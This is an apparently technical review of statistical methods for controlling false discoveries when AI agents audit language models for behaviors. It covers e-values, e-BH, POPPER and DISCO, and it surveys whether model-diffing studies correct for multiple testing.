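An e-value designed for the problem does better still. One such e-value is the likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the data under a specific alternative by their probability under the null. If the auditor expects a real behavior to produce a result about four standard errors from zero, the e-value for a result of *x* standard errors is exp(4*x* − 8), which reaches 2,000 at *x* = 3.90.

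Boosting recovers more. With 200 hypotheses and a 10% limit, e-BH never reports an e-value below 10, and it treats 1,100 no differently from 1,900. When the auditor knows how an e-value behaves under the null, Wang and Ramdas show how to multiply it by a factor that uses up this slack. The factor can be much larger if the e-values are positively dependent, the condition under which BH itself is safe. These are the p-values that a single discovery among 200 would need:

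| E-value | No boosting | Boosted, any dependence | Boosted, positive dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted, *k* = 0.5 | 0.00000006 | 0.0000013 | 0.0000025 |
| Converted, *k* = 0.1 | 0.000017 | 0.000028 | 0.00028 |
| Likelihood ratio aimed at 4 standard errors | 0.000048 | 0.000052 | 0.00046 |

The last figure nearly matches BH's 0.0005. Under arbitrary dependence, the fair comparison is with the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction. It needs a p-value of 0.000085, which beats every e-value in the middle column. Wang and Ramdas say that e-BH will usually have less power than BH when the e-values are just converted p-values, so an auditor with one fixed-size test per hypothesis has little reason to convert p-values to e-values. The case for e-values is much stronger when the agent decides during the audit how long to sample.

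Another improvement needs no extra information. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Bringing closure to FDR control*, developed closed e-BH, which considers every group of hypotheses that might be the true nulls. It allows a list of discoveries only if each group's average e-value is at least the false discovery proportion the list would have if that group were the true nulls, divided by *q*. With e-values of 60, 39 and 11 and a 5% limit, closed e-BH reports all three hypotheses, while e-BH reports the first two. (The article says e-BH reports only one, but 39 is above its second threshold of 30.) For a lone discovery among 200 hypotheses, the gain is small, because the other e-values do little to raise the average. Unlike BH, closed e-BH also keeps a form of its guarantee when the auditor chooses *q* after seeing the results.

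Even so, e-BH tends to be cautious. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that its actual FDR is often far below the limit, and that it loses power as a result. e-BH also needs *m* in advance, so the first of the three problems remains. *e-GAI* (2025) adapts LORD and SAFFRON to e-values that arrive one at a time. DISCO, the subject of the next section, lets e-BH use the number of hypotheses the agent actually tested.

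### Many experiments on one claim

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the running product to test a single broad claim, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2". In its system, POPPER, one agent proposes a narrower sub-hypothesis that the data can test. This agent sees table and column names but none of the data. A relevance checker discards proposals that don't follow from the main claim, and a second agent writes code to run the test. POPPER converts each p-value with *k* = 0.5, multiplies the results and accepts the claim when the product reaches 10, which limits the false positive rate to 10%.

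In the ZAP70 example, the first test had a p-value of 1.0, which halved the product from its starting value of 1. The second had a p-value of 0.0088 and raised the product to 2.67. The third failed and produced no p-value, and the fourth had a p-value of 0.00047. The published product is 30.78, half of what the three p-values give, so POPPER apparently counted the failed test as a p-value of 1.

Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of their datasets so that no real relationships remained. The first column of the table below covers claims from six fields, and the other two cover claims about genes.

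| Version | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

POPPER accepted 58% to 64% of the true claims. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes that they are independent and doesn't allow optional stopping. The relevance checker matters because the mathematics holds only if every sub-hypothesis is false whenever the main claim is false. An auditor might test "model B is more cautious" by checking whether B refers people to doctors more often. If B does so only because of a stock phrase, the product still grows and the broader claim passes. The false positive rate also depends on the language model running the system, and with Claude 3.5 Haiku it was 78% on the Interleukin-2 claims.

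The 10% limit applies to each claim separately, and Huang and colleagues leave FDR control to future work. If an auditor ran POPPER on the batch of 200, up to 18 of the 180 false hypotheses could pass on average. The auditor could in principle apply e-BH to the final products, but POPPER stops once a product reaches 10, and to report 20 findings, e-BH would need a product of at least 100 for each. The auditor would have to let the promising tests run longer.

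### Testing whether any failure exists

Zhou and colleagues test a broader claim, that a system has no failure mode at all. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of use, such as 5%, and on which average performance falls below a target. The auditor can use all earlier results to choose each new case. Suppose the target is 83% accuracy and the auditor bets that accuracy in the chosen group is 63%. A wrong answer multiplies the e-process by 0.37/0.17 = 2.18, and a correct one multiplies it by 0.63/0.83 = 0.76. If the group's true accuracy is 58%, the e-process typically reaches 20 after about 18 cases.

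They tried this on a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The automated auditor wasn't given the categories, but it learned to sample most from those where the system was less accurate (a rank correlation of −0.84 between sampling and accuracy).

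The method also tests the opposite null hypothesis, that the auditor's search will find a failure within a set budget. Rejecting it means that the system passed the audit. At most one of the two nulls can be true, so testing each at 5% keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%, but only over this pair. Rejecting the first null shows that some failing group exists but doesn't identify it, so the method produces no list of behaviors on which to control the false discovery rate.

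How informative a pass is depends on the search that produced it. In simulations on science questions with a planted weakness in chemistry, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed the flawed system. These passes were statistically correct because the searches had found nothing, but Zhou and colleagues warn that readers could mistake such a pass for evidence that the system is robust.

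## DISCO: an adaptive search with a guaranteed false discovery rate

Madras and colleagues designed DISCO (Discovery through Iterative Search with Coarsened e-processes) for agents that decide what to test as they go, and so can't specify the number of hypotheses for e-BH in advance.

DISCO addresses a search problem called behavior discovery. The auditor has a target model, a class of hypotheses (in practice, anything the proposer can write down) and a budget of *B* queries. Each hypothesis has its own distribution of queries, such as requests for dessert recipes, and a test that turns the model's answers into a p-value. The auditor has to return as many true hypotheses as possible while keeping the false discovery rate at or below a chosen limit.

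### Five methods that never test their findings

To see how auditing agents do without any error control, Madras and colleagues ran five prompting methods on five tasks.

| Task | What the hypotheses describe | Typical baseline rate | Queries per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word Count | Dishes whose English recipe is shorter than the French one | 10% | 900 |
| Hedging | Contested topics on which answers contain no hedging words | 33% | 600 |
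| Cats | Prompts that produce orange cats | 20% | 400 |
| Handedness | Activities for which images rarely show left-handed people | 10% | 400 |
| Symmetry | Patterns that a model mirrors correctly more, or less, than 90% of the time | 90% | 400 |

Software counts the words and the hedges, and it also scores the mirrored patterns. A language model judges the cats and hands. Word Count has three versions, each with a different proposer (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5). The target model is always Gemini 3.5 Flash.

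The simplest method, self-report, asks the target model to describe its own behavior and sends it no task queries at all. Uniform probing spreads queries evenly over a fixed list of categories and writes one hypothesis per category from the observed rates. Repeated-sample probing covers fewer categories but samples each query at least twice. In adaptive red teaming, the proposer writes small batches of edge cases and chooses each batch after reading the last answers. The investigator agent also adapts, and keeps a running log of every query and answer. None of the five runs a statistical test. These are their estimated false discovery rates, based on retesting each finding with 100 new queries:

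| Method | Word Count (Gemini) | Word Count (GPT-4o) | Word Count (Claude) | Hedging | Text average | Cats | Handedness | Symmetry | Image average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 95% | 80% | 97% | 100% | 93% | 35% | 72% | 94% | 67% |
| Uniform probing | 68% | 56% | 57% | 98% | 70% | 49% | 100% | 53% | 67% |
| Repeated-sample probing | 82% | 20% | 52% | 100% | 63% | 38% | 80% | 59% | 59% |
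| Adaptive red teaming | 83% | 75% | 8% | 15% | 45% | 31% | 74% | 48% | 51% |
| Investigator agent | 19% | 31% | 45% | 14% | 27% | 46% | 71% | 41% | 53% |

The article's text gives the range of these rates as 40% to 100%, but its tables include rates as low as 8%. The best method on the text tasks still gets about one finding in four wrong.

A method that does well with one proposer may do badly with another. On the same recipe task, adaptive red teaming had a false discovery rate of 83% with Gemini and 8% with Claude, while the investigator agent did better with Gemini. The number of findings is also a poor guide to how many are false. The prompt asks for up to a set number of findings, and the four methods in which a language model writes the findings evidently always reached that limit. Each averaged exactly 7.5 findings in all four text settings, whether 8% or 100% of them were false.

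Some of the false findings are plausible guesses about which tasks are hard for models. In one Symmetry run, self-report produced the finding that the image model GPT Image 2 falls below 90% accuracy on dense patterns and non-white backgrounds. In the retest, the model got 99 of 100 right.

### Spending half the budget on a test

An auditor can keep any of these methods and add a test at the end. Madras and colleagues added e-BH with a 10% limit to the even split between searching and testing described earlier. The last column below compares the average number of findings, with and without e-BH, that passed the retest at the 0.05 level.

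| Method | FDR with e-BH, text | FDR with e-BH, images | Verified findings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 1% | 19% | 38% |
| Uniform probing | 2% | 7% | 54% |
| Repeated-sample probing | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| Adaptive red teaming | 0% | 10% | 21% |
| Investigator agent | 2% | 10% | 28% |

The false discovery rate falls sharply in every setting. True discoveries also fall, by 36% on average, for two reasons that the experiment doesn't separate. The search has only half as many queries, and e-BH requires strong evidence from small samples. On Symmetry, for example, each of eight hypotheses gets only 25 of the 200 test queries. Strong behaviors are still found despite both limits. On Hedging, the investigator agent averaged 6.2 verified findings without e-BH and 6.15 with it.

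Giving every hypothesis the same number of test queries is also wasteful, because a hypothesis that looks unlikely to pass after ten answers gets as many queries as one that needs a few more to pass.

### One hypothesis in DISCO's loop

DISCO mixes searching and testing. It works in rounds of 20 to 50 queries:

1. A selector, which is a language model whose memory DISCO clears every round, picks an earlier hypothesis or writes a new one.
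2. If the hypothesis is new, another agent commits to a test, a direction and a baseline rate before it sees any answers.
3. A separate model call, which sees the task, the hypothesis and the queries already used for it, writes new queries.
4. The target model answers them, a judge or a program labels the answers, and the test gives a p-value *p*.
5. DISCO multiplies the hypothesis's e-process, which starts at 1, by *k* × *p*^(*k* − 1).
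6. It freezes the hypothesis permanently if the e-process has reached a ceiling, set at 50, or if the hypothesis has had three rounds. It also abandons a hypothesis whose e-process drops below 0.99.
7. When the budget runs out, DISCO runs e-BH on all the e-processes, using the number of hypotheses it tested.

Suppose the hypothesis is that English stew recipes are shorter than French ones more than 10% of the time. Each round compares 30 pairs of recipes, and *k* is 0.2, one of the values in the article's worked examples.

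| Round | English recipe shorter | p-value | Multiplier | E-process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 30 | 0.073 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 8 of 30 | 0.0078 | 9.7 | 15.7 |
| 3 | 7 of 30 | 0.026 | 3.7 | 59 |

The e-process passes 50 in the third round, and DISCO freezes it. (DISCO also makes a small random adjustment to each p-value, which this example leaves out.)

Abandoning weak hypotheses early saves most of the budget that false ones would use. With *k* = 0.2, any p-value above 0.136 in the first round ends the test, so about 86% of false hypotheses get only one round. But it also misses some real behaviors. If English stew recipes are shorter 20% of the time, twice the baseline, the first round has a 43% chance of producing five or fewer such recipes, and DISCO then drops the hypothesis permanently.

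### Why the selector sees so little

The selector in step 1 never reads the target model's answers. It gets a table that lists, for each past hypothesis, the number of rounds it has had and a coarse label for its evidence: weak (below 0.99), moderate, or strong (50 or more). e-BH's guarantee can fail without this restriction, even though it limits the search.

In Wang and Ramdas's proof, described earlier, the false discovery proportion is at most *q*/*K* times the sum of the e-values of the true nulls, where *K* is the number of hypotheses. If *K* is fixed, the average of that bound is at most *q*. The average can exceed *q* if the agent decides when to stop proposing hypotheses, because *K* can then be small exactly when a false hypothesis has a large e-value by chance.

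Suppose every hypothesis is false and the limit on the false discovery rate is 10%. The agent makes an all-or-nothing bet on each hypothesis. The first pays $10 with probability 1/10, the second $20 with probability 1/20, and so on, so each bet is worth $1 on average and is a valid e-value. The agent stops testing at its first win. If it wins on hypothesis *i*, e-BH needs an e-value of *i*/0.10, or 10*i*, to report a discovery, which is what the bet paid. The chance of a win within 30 hypotheses, and therefore the false discovery rate, is about 33% instead of 10%.

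The safe alternative is to set *K* to the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows. Madras and colleagues call this method BUW-EBH (bandit uniform-weighted e-BH). In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses which of many slot machines to try. *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (2021) showed that e-BH stays valid in bandit problems under any exploration strategy and stopping time. A budget of 900 queries in rounds of 30 allows at most 30 hypotheses, so *K* is 30. If the agent spends ten of those rounds on repeat tests, it tests only 20 hypotheses, but a single discovery still needs an e-value of 300, rather than the 200 it would need if *K* were 20.

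DISCO can use the smaller number because the selector receives only the bin each e-process is in. The agent's next step can't depend on whether a false hypothesis's e-process in the moderate bin has reached 2 or 40, so *K* can't depend on it either.

### The two terms of the guarantee

With just two bins, below the ceiling and above it, the guarantee before a run starts is

FDR ≤ *q* × *E*ₐ + *K* × *P*ₕ.

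Here *q* is the limit that e-BH uses at the end (α in the article), and *K* is the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows. *E*ₐ is the average e-process of a true null that has stayed below the ceiling, and *P*ₕ is the chance that a true null ever reaches the ceiling.

The second term covers runs in which at least one false hypothesis reaches the ceiling. The union bound limits the probability of this to *K* × *P*ₕ, and the proof uses the worst case for these runs, in which every finding is false. In all other runs, every false hypothesis is below the ceiling and has an average e-process of at most *E*ₐ, however many hypotheses are tested. The usual e-BH argument then limits the average false discovery proportion to *q* × *E*ₐ.

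*E*ₐ is usually below 1, which helps. With *k* = 0.2, a single null e-value averages exactly 1, but a quarter of that average comes from the one outcome in 1,000 that reaches 50. Without those outcomes, the average is 0.75. Simulation gives a *P*ₕ of 0.0026 for three rounds. With 30 hypotheses and *q* = 5%, the bound is

0.05 × 0.75 + 30 × 0.0026 = 0.0375 + 0.078, or about 12%.

This bound is too high, because a total of 30 rounds isn't enough for three on each of 30 hypotheses. Allowing for that lowers the bound to 6.8%, and running e-BH at 2.6% lowers it further to 5%. Raising the ceiling to 200 and *k* to 0.5 makes false crossings so rare that the bound is 5.2% even without allowing for the limited rounds, but real behaviors then need more evidence to reach the ceiling.

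The proof needs four assumptions:

- The selector can't return to a frozen hypothesis.
- The auditor fixes the bins in advance, and they are all that the selector learns about the answers.
- The p-values of true nulls are valid and follow a known distribution, normally the uniform one.
- Sampling is memoryless, as defined earlier.

DISCO's software can enforce the first two, and any static model meets the fourth. The third is harder to meet. If the hypothesis claims a rate above 10% and the true rate is 3%, the p-values will be larger than uniform ones. Madras and colleagues give a bound for this case, *q* + *K*/ceiling, which is useless here because 30/50 alone is 60%. But larger p-values make a false hypothesis less likely to reach the ceiling, so *P*ₕ can't rise, and *E*ₐ can't exceed 1. The 12% bound therefore becomes at most 13%. P-values that are too small, because of a biased judge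 or near-duplicate queries, would do far more harm.

### A guarantee calculated after the run

The selector in the language model experiments has three bins, which weakens the advance guarantee. A false hypothesis in the moderate bin has a higher average e-process (5.3 in one of the article's examples), and the bound for *q* = 5% rises to 28%. Those experiments therefore use a second bound, which the auditor calculates after the run.

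Suppose DISCO tested 20 hypotheses, and eight reached the ceiling while it abandoned the other twelve after one round. With *k* = 0.2, a false hypothesis abandoned at that stage has an average e-value of 0.38. If no false hypothesis reached the ceiling, all the false ones are among the twelve, and the average in the e-BH bound is at most 12 × 0.38/20 = 0.23. DISCO can then run e-BH at 0.10/0.23, or 44%, and still keep the false discovery rate at 10%. Each of the eight needs an e-value of 5.7 to pass, and all have at least 50.

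In a run like this, the ceiling keeps false findings out, and e-BH has little effect. The chance that any of 20 false hypotheses reaches 50 is about 4%, so for findings that reached the ceiling, DISCO in effect limits the family-wise error rate, much as Bonferroni's correction does.

That 4% is also the chance that the guarantee fails. In the experiments, this chance averaged 4.1% on the text tasks and 2.3% on the image tasks, so Madras and colleagues describe the 10% limit as holding with about 97% probability. If every finding were false in the remaining runs, the overall false discovery rate could be about 13%. An auditor who wants 10% overall can run DISCO with a 5% limit, which reduces verified findings only slightly, from 7.1 to 6.7 per run on the text tasks and from 6.9 to 6.7 on the image tasks.

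### A test with known answers

In a synthetic version of the problem, each behavior is a region in an abstract space and each hypothesis is a point in that space. A query returns 1 or 0. The chance of a 1 is highest at the center of a region and falls to 25% far from any region, where hypotheses are false. The regions are sparse, so most hypotheses an agent tries are false.

Madras and colleagues compared DISCO and BUW-EBH with a simpler rule that reports a hypothesis as soon as its e-process passes 1/*q*, which is 10 for a 10% limit. This rule limits the chance that any given false hypothesis passes, but doesn't adjust for how many hypotheses the agent tests. They tuned each method separately and ran it 1,000 times at limits of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%.

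DISCO and BUW-EBH always stayed below the limit, while the simple rule always exceeded it. The simple rule made findings in the most regions, followed by DISCO and then BUW-EBH, but every method missed most of the regions. These results confirm the mathematics in a setting built to satisfy its assumptions, so they can't show how well DISCO works when a language model writes its own queries.

### Results on the five tasks

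These are the average numbers of verified findings per run, all with a 10% limit:

| Task | DISCO | BUW-EBH | Simple rule | Investigator agent with e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word Count (Gemini) | 7.7 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| Word Count (GPT-4o) | 3.1 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Word Count (Claude) | 6.0 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| Hedging | 11.7 | 6.5 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| **Text average** | **7.1** | **4.4** | **7.9** | **3.0** |
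| Cats | 6.5 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Handedness | 13.2 | 8.2 | 11.6 | 1.9 |
| Symmetry | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| **Image average** | **6.9** | **4.1** | **5.9** | **2.4** |

DISCO made over 60% more discoveries than BUW-EBH on both kinds of task, and its estimated false discovery rate averaged 1% or less. Rates this far below the limit are typical of e-BH.

Madras and colleagues suggest that Symmetry is the exception because language models have poor intuitions about which patterns are hard to mirror. The design of the task probably matters too. Each round uses 50 queries and a run can test at most eight hypotheses, so correcting for the seven or so actually tested gains little over correcting for all eight. Success is also hard to prove against a 90% baseline. A perfect 50 out of 50 has a p-value of 0.005, which with *k* = 0.2 gives an e-value of 13.5, so confirming a hypothesis usually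 takes two of the eight rounds.

The DISCO column averages the results of two versions. One has three bins, and its selector receives no answers. The other has infinitely many bins, and its selector receives the exact e-processes and summaries of the answers, like the selector in BUW-EBH. This is allowed because the bound calculated after the run can use the actual e-processes instead of averages for each bin. However, a single hypothesis that ends just below the ceiling can make that bound much worse.

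On the text tasks, the three-bin version had 8.9 verified findings per run and the other version had 5.3. BUW-EBH, which had the same information as that other version, had 4.4, and the confidence intervals for the two overlapped widely. Most of DISCO's advantage on text therefore came from the three-bin version, which saw less information. Hiding the answers may have pushed the selector toward new hypotheses, or the stricter bound may have reduced the other version's findings. These two effects can't be separated in this experiment. On the image tasks, the two versions were nearly equal, at 7.0 and 6.8, and both were well ahead of BUW-EBH.

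These are counts of hypotheses, not distinct behaviors, so 13 findings about Handedness may all describe a single bias toward right-handed people. The selector's prompt discourages trivial rewordings, but Madras and colleagues count distinct behaviors only in the synthetic test.

### Why the simple rule did so well

On the real tasks, the rule that failed the synthetic test had a false discovery rate of about 1%, the same as DISCO, and produced more verified findings than DISCO on text. This is probably because a large share of the hypotheses were true. A Handedness run can test at most 20 hypotheses, and DISCO verified 13, so at least about two-thirds were true.

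The rule is also stricter than its 10% limit suggests. With *k* = 0.2, reaching 10 in one round requires a p-value of 0.0075, and a false hypothesis reaches 10 within three rounds only about 1.2% of the time. If 5 of 20 hypotheses are false, they produce 0.06 false findings on average, in a list of up to 15. But if 99 of 100 are false, they produce an average of 1.2 false findings, alongside at most one real one.

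The real tasks are therefore weak evidence for DISCO's guarantee, because a method without a guarantee did just as well. The tasks were easy in this respect because each came with instructions that pointed the proposer toward a behavior the researchers expected to find. An auditor who compares two nearly identical models, as Pope and colleagues did with the version trained to forget Harry Potter, may be much closer to the synthetic case. Madras and colleagues say the simple rule may be useful when the auditor doesn't need a guarantee, but the auditor can't know beforehand how many of the proposer's hypotheses will be true.

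### How far replication can measure false findings

Nobody has a list of Gemini 3.5 Flash's true behaviors, so all the false discovery rates on the real tasks are estimates. For each finding, a fresh agent is told to try to disprove the hypothesis, writes 100 new queries, and calculates a new p-value. The main estimate, Storey's, is double the share of findings with a retest p-value above 0.5, capped at 100%. Doubling is correct when half of the false findings have p-values above 0.5. But when the true rate is far from the baseline in the opposite direction to the hypothesis, as in the Symmetry example with 99 correct out of 100, nearly every false finding has a p-value above 0.5, and doubling counts each of those findings twice.

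Madras and colleagues also report a cruder measure, the share of findings with a retest p-value above 0.05. It counts real behaviors as false if they are too weak to show up in 100 queries. On the text tasks, switching to this measure lowers the false discovery rate for self-report from 93% to 84%, but raises it from 27% to 38% for the investigator agent, from 1% to 5% for BUW-EBH, and from under 1% to 3% for DISCO. Under both measures, the rate is far lower for tested findings than for untested ones.

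A bigger weakness is that the same language model runs both the search and the retest. If it writes unusual recipe requests, or misreads which hand a person in an image is using, it will probably do so both times, and the false finding will replicate. The two text tasks avoid part of this problem because software measures the answers. The retest also doesn't test whether a pattern holds for prompts written by anyone else, which Madras and colleagues leave to future work.

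### Tested findings that still exceeded the limit

The prompting methods sometimes exceeded a 10% false discovery rate even with e-BH, which should have kept the rate below that level. On Handedness, the estimated rates were 29% for self-report, 21% for adaptive red teaming, 20% for repeated-sample probing and 17% for the investigator agent. The 95% confidence intervals for the first three are entirely above 10%. e-BH allows any dependence between e-values, so overlapping hypotheses can't be the cause. Either the e-values were invalid, or the retest checked a different claim from the original test.

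The prompts make the second explanation plausible. DISCO's selector must state the measurement method and baseline rate in each hypothesis. The prompting methods only have to describe the kind of query and the expected response, and the agent running the retest is told to choose a reasonable baseline. A hypothesis such as "The model mostly draws right-handed guitarists" could pass against a baseline of 50% and fail against one of 90%. Madras and colleagues also suspect that their prompts for these methods produced fewer testable hypotheses.

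If so, vague wording also inflates the rates for the same methods without e-BH, and some of those findings are vague rather than false. This makes the comparison with DISCO harder to interpret, although a finding too vague to replicate isn't much use either.

Invalid e-values are a risk whenever an agent runs its own tests. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) warns that code written by a language model might accidentally train on validation data and produce p-values so low that no correction can help. DISCO reduces this risk by giving its agents a fixed set of statistical tools and making them commit to one test before they write any queries. These precautions take almost no extra work, and an auditor could use them with Bonferroni's correction or BH just as well.

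### From thirty hypotheses to two hundred

DISCO has not been tested on a batch of 200 hypotheses. The budgets for these experiments allow at most 30 hypotheses per run on the text tasks, 20 on Cats and Handedness, and eight on Symmetry, and a typical run ends with about ten findings or fewer.

The same mathematics applies to larger batches, but the settings would have to change. The chance that some false hypothesis reaches the ceiling grows in proportion to the number tested, so with 200 hypotheses and a ceiling of 50, it could be as high as 40%. Keeping that chance at 4% would require a ceiling of about 400, again with *k* = 0.2 and three rounds. To reach that ceiling in one round, a hypothesis would need a p-value of 0.000075, compared with 0.001 for a ceiling of 50. Testing 200 hypotheses with 30 queries each would also use 6,000 queries in the first round, nearly seven times the largest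 budget in the experiments, before the agent could return to promising ones.

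## What automated auditing papers report and leave out

DISCO corrects for the number of hypotheses it tests, as do Pope and colleagues' pipeline and Arcuschin and colleagues' bias search. Four recent studies of model diffing, which compares two language models to find differences that nobody specified in advance, report no such correction.

Two of the four use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks text down into thousands of features. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses one to compare models' answers, and *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses one to compare how well models predict existing text. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares an autoencoder method with one that uses only language models. A 2026 research update from Google DeepMind gives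 the whole task to an agent.

Two further studies test hypotheses that people wrote. Abeliuk and colleagues audit the advice given to users with different Chilean names. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI reviewers use more tokens on badly structured code.

| Study | Hypotheses | Fresh test data | Test | Correction | Family |
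|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Up to 10 per comparison, 25 reported in six comparisons | No | None; a gap above 1 point counts | None in main text | None declared |
| Tjuatja and Neubig | 3,000 features filtered by size of difference; 8 hypotheses tested, 6 significant | Yes, for the 8 | Mann-Whitney | None in main text | None declared |
| Kempf and colleagues | 40 per comparison from the autoencoder method | Yes, 500 prompts | None; accuracy and frequency | None reported | None declared |
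| Google DeepMind | 50 runs per comparison, nearly 50 findings, 3 published | The agent's own later prompts | The agent's judgment at "5 percent" | None reported | None declared |
| Abeliuk and colleagues | Nine topics, three models, about 12 measures plus word counts | Not needed | Welch, Mann-Whitney, log-odds | BH, for words only | Words within one comparison |
| Gullstrand Heander and colleagues | 1 main, 3 secondary, the rest exploratory | Yes | Mixed model, rank correlation | Holm and BH | The 3 secondary; all exploratory |
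| Pope and colleagues | 200 per modification, about 11 to 146 reported | Yes | Mann-Whitney | BH | Each prompt bank |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | 647 proposed, 52 findings | Yes | McNemar | Bonferroni | Each model and task |
| Madras and colleagues (DISCO) | Up to 30 per run, about 7 reported | Yes | E-process | e-BH | Each run |

These nine studies are only a sample, so they can't show how common correction is. "None reported" means that the article describes no correction, though the researchers may have run one.

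### Testing on the data that suggested the hypothesis

Jiang and colleagues collect answers from two or more models to the same 1,000 or 2,000 prompts. Their autoencoder has 65,536 features, each of which responds to a different property of text, such as slang or Markdown tables. Software counts how many of each model's answers contain each feature and keeps the 200 features with the largest differences. A language model condenses these into at most ten hypotheses. A judge then checks the same answers for the behavior each hypothesis describes, and the researchers call the hypothesis valid if the two rates of that behavior differ by more than one percentage point.

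A threshold of one percentage point is easy to pass by chance. Suppose two models both show a property in 20% of their answers. With 1,000 independent answers from each, the first model's observed rate will exceed the second's by more than one percentage point about 29% of the time. The chance is higher if the software picked the property because it looked different in those same answers.

Even so, chance can't explain most of the findings. Of the 25 valid hypotheses from the autoencoder, 20 have differences of 13 points or more. If we count all 65,536 features as tested hypotheses, a difference of 11 points is enough to pass Bonferroni's correction at 5% with 1,000 answers per model. This count is rough because a hypothesis can combine several features. When several models are involved, the researchers also compare the target model with whichever of the nine others has the highest rate,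 which makes a win by chance less likely.

The four smallest differences, from 1.2 to 2.6 points, have no such margin. For example, a reader can't tell whether Gemini 2.5 Pro really agrees sarcastically or insincerely 1.2 points more often than Grok-4.

Tjuatja and Neubig also select features using the same data that produced them, but then test a few on new text. They took eight strings, such as tabs, commas and "https", from their features for Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B, and predicted which model would write each one more often. They compared 500 new texts from each model and found six of the eight differences significant at the 5% level.

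A reader can add the correction using the published p-values, which are 0.0000085, 0.000048, 0.00073, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.16. The eighth string, "morrow", never appeared. With a threshold of 0.00625 for eight tests, Bonferroni's correction keeps three findings, and so does Holm's rule. BH at 5% keeps all six findings with p-values below 0.05, because the sixth-smallest p-value, 0.03, is below its threshold of 0.0375.

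When "morrow" didn't appear, the researchers searched 5,000 generations and found it 20 times in Llama's and never in OLMo's. They treat this as support for their hypothesis. But the 20 uses may come from a few old-fashioned stories, and collecting more data after an inconclusive result calls for a sequential test. The eight tests also leave out the many features that software can't measure by counting a string.

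### Accuracy on 500 new prompts

Kempf and colleagues use held-out data for every hypothesis. One of their two methods follows VibeCheck, a 2025 system by Dunlap and colleagues. In this method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, software clusters the differences, and the model turns each cluster into a hypothesis. The other method adapts the autoencoder approach of Jiang and colleagues. Both methods use answers to 1,000 prompts from real users.

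A judge then examines pairs of answers to 500 other prompts. For each pair, it picks the answer that shows the hypothesized behavior more strongly, or picks neither. The judge isn't told which model the hypothesis names, and software randomly swaps the order of the answers. *Frequency* is the share of prompts on which the judge picks an answer. *Accuracy* is the share of those picks that match the hypothesis.

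If the models don't differ, each pick is a coin toss, so the expected accuracy is 50%. The paper reports no significance test, but a reader can reconstruct one from the two percentages, using the same coin-toss calculation as McNemar's test.

| Hypothesis | Frequency | Accuracy | Correct picks | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 17 of 17 | 0.000008 |
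| Fine-tuned Qwen promotes aggressive growth strategies and uses more pronouns that refer back | 3.4% | 82.4% | 14 of 17 | 0.006 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma is more repetitive or nonsensical | 7.0% | 88.6% | 31 of 35 | 0.000002 |
| The newer Gemini structures its answers more clearly | 87.4% | 70.0% | 306 of 437 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |

The article lists 18 example hypotheses with these percentages. Seventeen have p-values of 0.000008 or less, which would pass a Bonferroni correction for thousands of hypotheses. The other, about growth strategies, has a p-value of 0.006, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00125 for the 40 hypotheses that the autoencoder method writes per comparison. BH at 5% would keep it as long as five of the others had smaller p-values. It is probably real, because the model studied was trained on risky financial advice.

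The researchers selected these 18 examples, and the rest are weaker on average in at least one comparison. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the hypotheses from the clustering method had an average accuracy of 63.4%. All three published examples are above that, so the others must average less. An accuracy of about 60% is strong evidence if the judge made 250 picks (p = 0.001) but almost none if it made 17 (p = 0.31). The article gives confidence intervals for each method's average accuracy, which don't help a reader decide about a particular hypothesis.

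The article also reports an acceptance rate, the share of hypotheses that the judge accepts on the 1,000 pairs that generated them. A low rate shows that the method produces hypotheses that its own evidence doesn't support. For the Gemma model, apparently only 15 of the 40 autoencoder hypotheses were accepted. A high rate isn't evidence that the differences are real, because two identical models would also differ by chance in 1,000 pairs, and the judge would find those differences again in the same pairs. Filtering on acceptance is still safe because it doesn't use the 500 held-out prompts.

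Held-out prompts don't protect against a mistaken judge. In a follow-up on whether answers assume a female user, the judge treated two nearly identical remarks about modest dress "especially for women" differently. Kempf and colleagues therefore checked several findings without a judge. The fine-tuned Qwen's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. Markdown tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable Gemini's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. Software can measure many stylistic differences, but not whether advice is harmful.

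### Fifty runs and three findings

Google DeepMind's agent writes its own prompts, starting each run from one of 50 seed prompts, such as a request for a haiku about a rainy Monday. It has up to ten turns and can request up to five samples at a time from each model. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical until the evidence is strong enough to reject this "at the 5 percent significance level", and to report that it found no difference if the evidence falls short.

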